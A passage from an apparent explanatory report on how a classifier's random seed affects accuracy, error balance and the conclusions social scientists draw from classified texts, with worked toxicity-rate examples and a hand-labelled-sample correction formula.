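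The most useful thing to publish is a table of the label each model gave each test text. For 35 models and 10,000 texts, the table would hold 350,000 labels and fit in a file smaller than a megabyte. Other researchers could use it to calculate the spread of accuracy, arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement, run paired tests between models, and find the contested texts. The developer should also state what the seed controlled and include the failed runs. Labels on the test texts alone wouldn't show which features the models rely on, so the table should also cover a diagnostic set if one exists.

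### Conclusions drawn from classified texts

Social scientists use classifiers to label large collections of text and then draw conclusions from the totals, such as whether hostile comments became more common after an election. No published study appears to have measured how a text classifier's seed affects such conclusions. The closest evidence comes from medical statistics, where researchers use machine learning to adjust estimates of a treatment's effect for differences between patients.

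Williams and Schuler simulated one dataset of 100 patients and estimated a treatment's effect on a yes-or-no outcome 1,000 times, each with a different seed. The seed affected both the random forests and the way the program split the data. When the program split the data into two parts, 90% of seed pairs gave estimates more than one percentage point apart, compared with 79% when it used ten parts. They describe how a statistician who finds no effect could exploit this by changing the seed and submitting the significant result that follows.

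Averaging 80 runs hardly changed these percentages. If the runs were independent, averaging should have cut the spread about ninefold, so perhaps they all used the same split of the data. A method that added subsamples until the estimated spread was small enough reduced the share of pairs to 1%, typically with about 400 subsamples. The dataset was very small, and larger ones should give steadier estimates.

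For classified texts, the main danger is that equally accurate models can make different kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic. Model A misses 400 toxic comments and wrongly flags 180, while model B misses 200 and wrongly flags 380. Both make 580 errors, so both are 94.2% accurate. But A flags 780 comments in total and B flags 1,180, so a researcher using A would report that 7.8% of comments are toxic, while one using B would report 11.8%. The usual margin of error for a sample this size, about 0.6 points, accounts only for variation in which comments are sampled.

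Seeds can greatly change this balance of errors. In *Persuasion Index*, RoBERTa's recall on a dataset from Anthropic averaged 0.42 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30, while its accuracy averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.11. With accuracy that low, these models had learned little, and better classifiers would probably vary less.

Comparisons between groups may be just as unstable. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had error rates that differed greatly between groups, but most of this apparent unfairness disappeared when they averaged over many models. They conclude that researchers should revisit earlier fairness findings based on only a few models. They trained the models on different resamples of the data, so their experiments didn't isolate the effect of the seed.

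A researcher can correct a total by labelling a random sample of the comments by hand. The sample gives estimates of the model's recall, R, and of F, the share of non-toxic comments that it wrongly flags. The corrected share of toxic comments is

(flagged share − F) / (R − F)

For model A, this is (0.078 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02), or 10%, and model B's figures also give 10%. The correction removes the difference between seeds and any error they all share, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. To compare two groups or periods, the researcher needs a sample from each, since the model may make different errors in them. If the label is subjective, the corrected figure also depends on who labels the sample.
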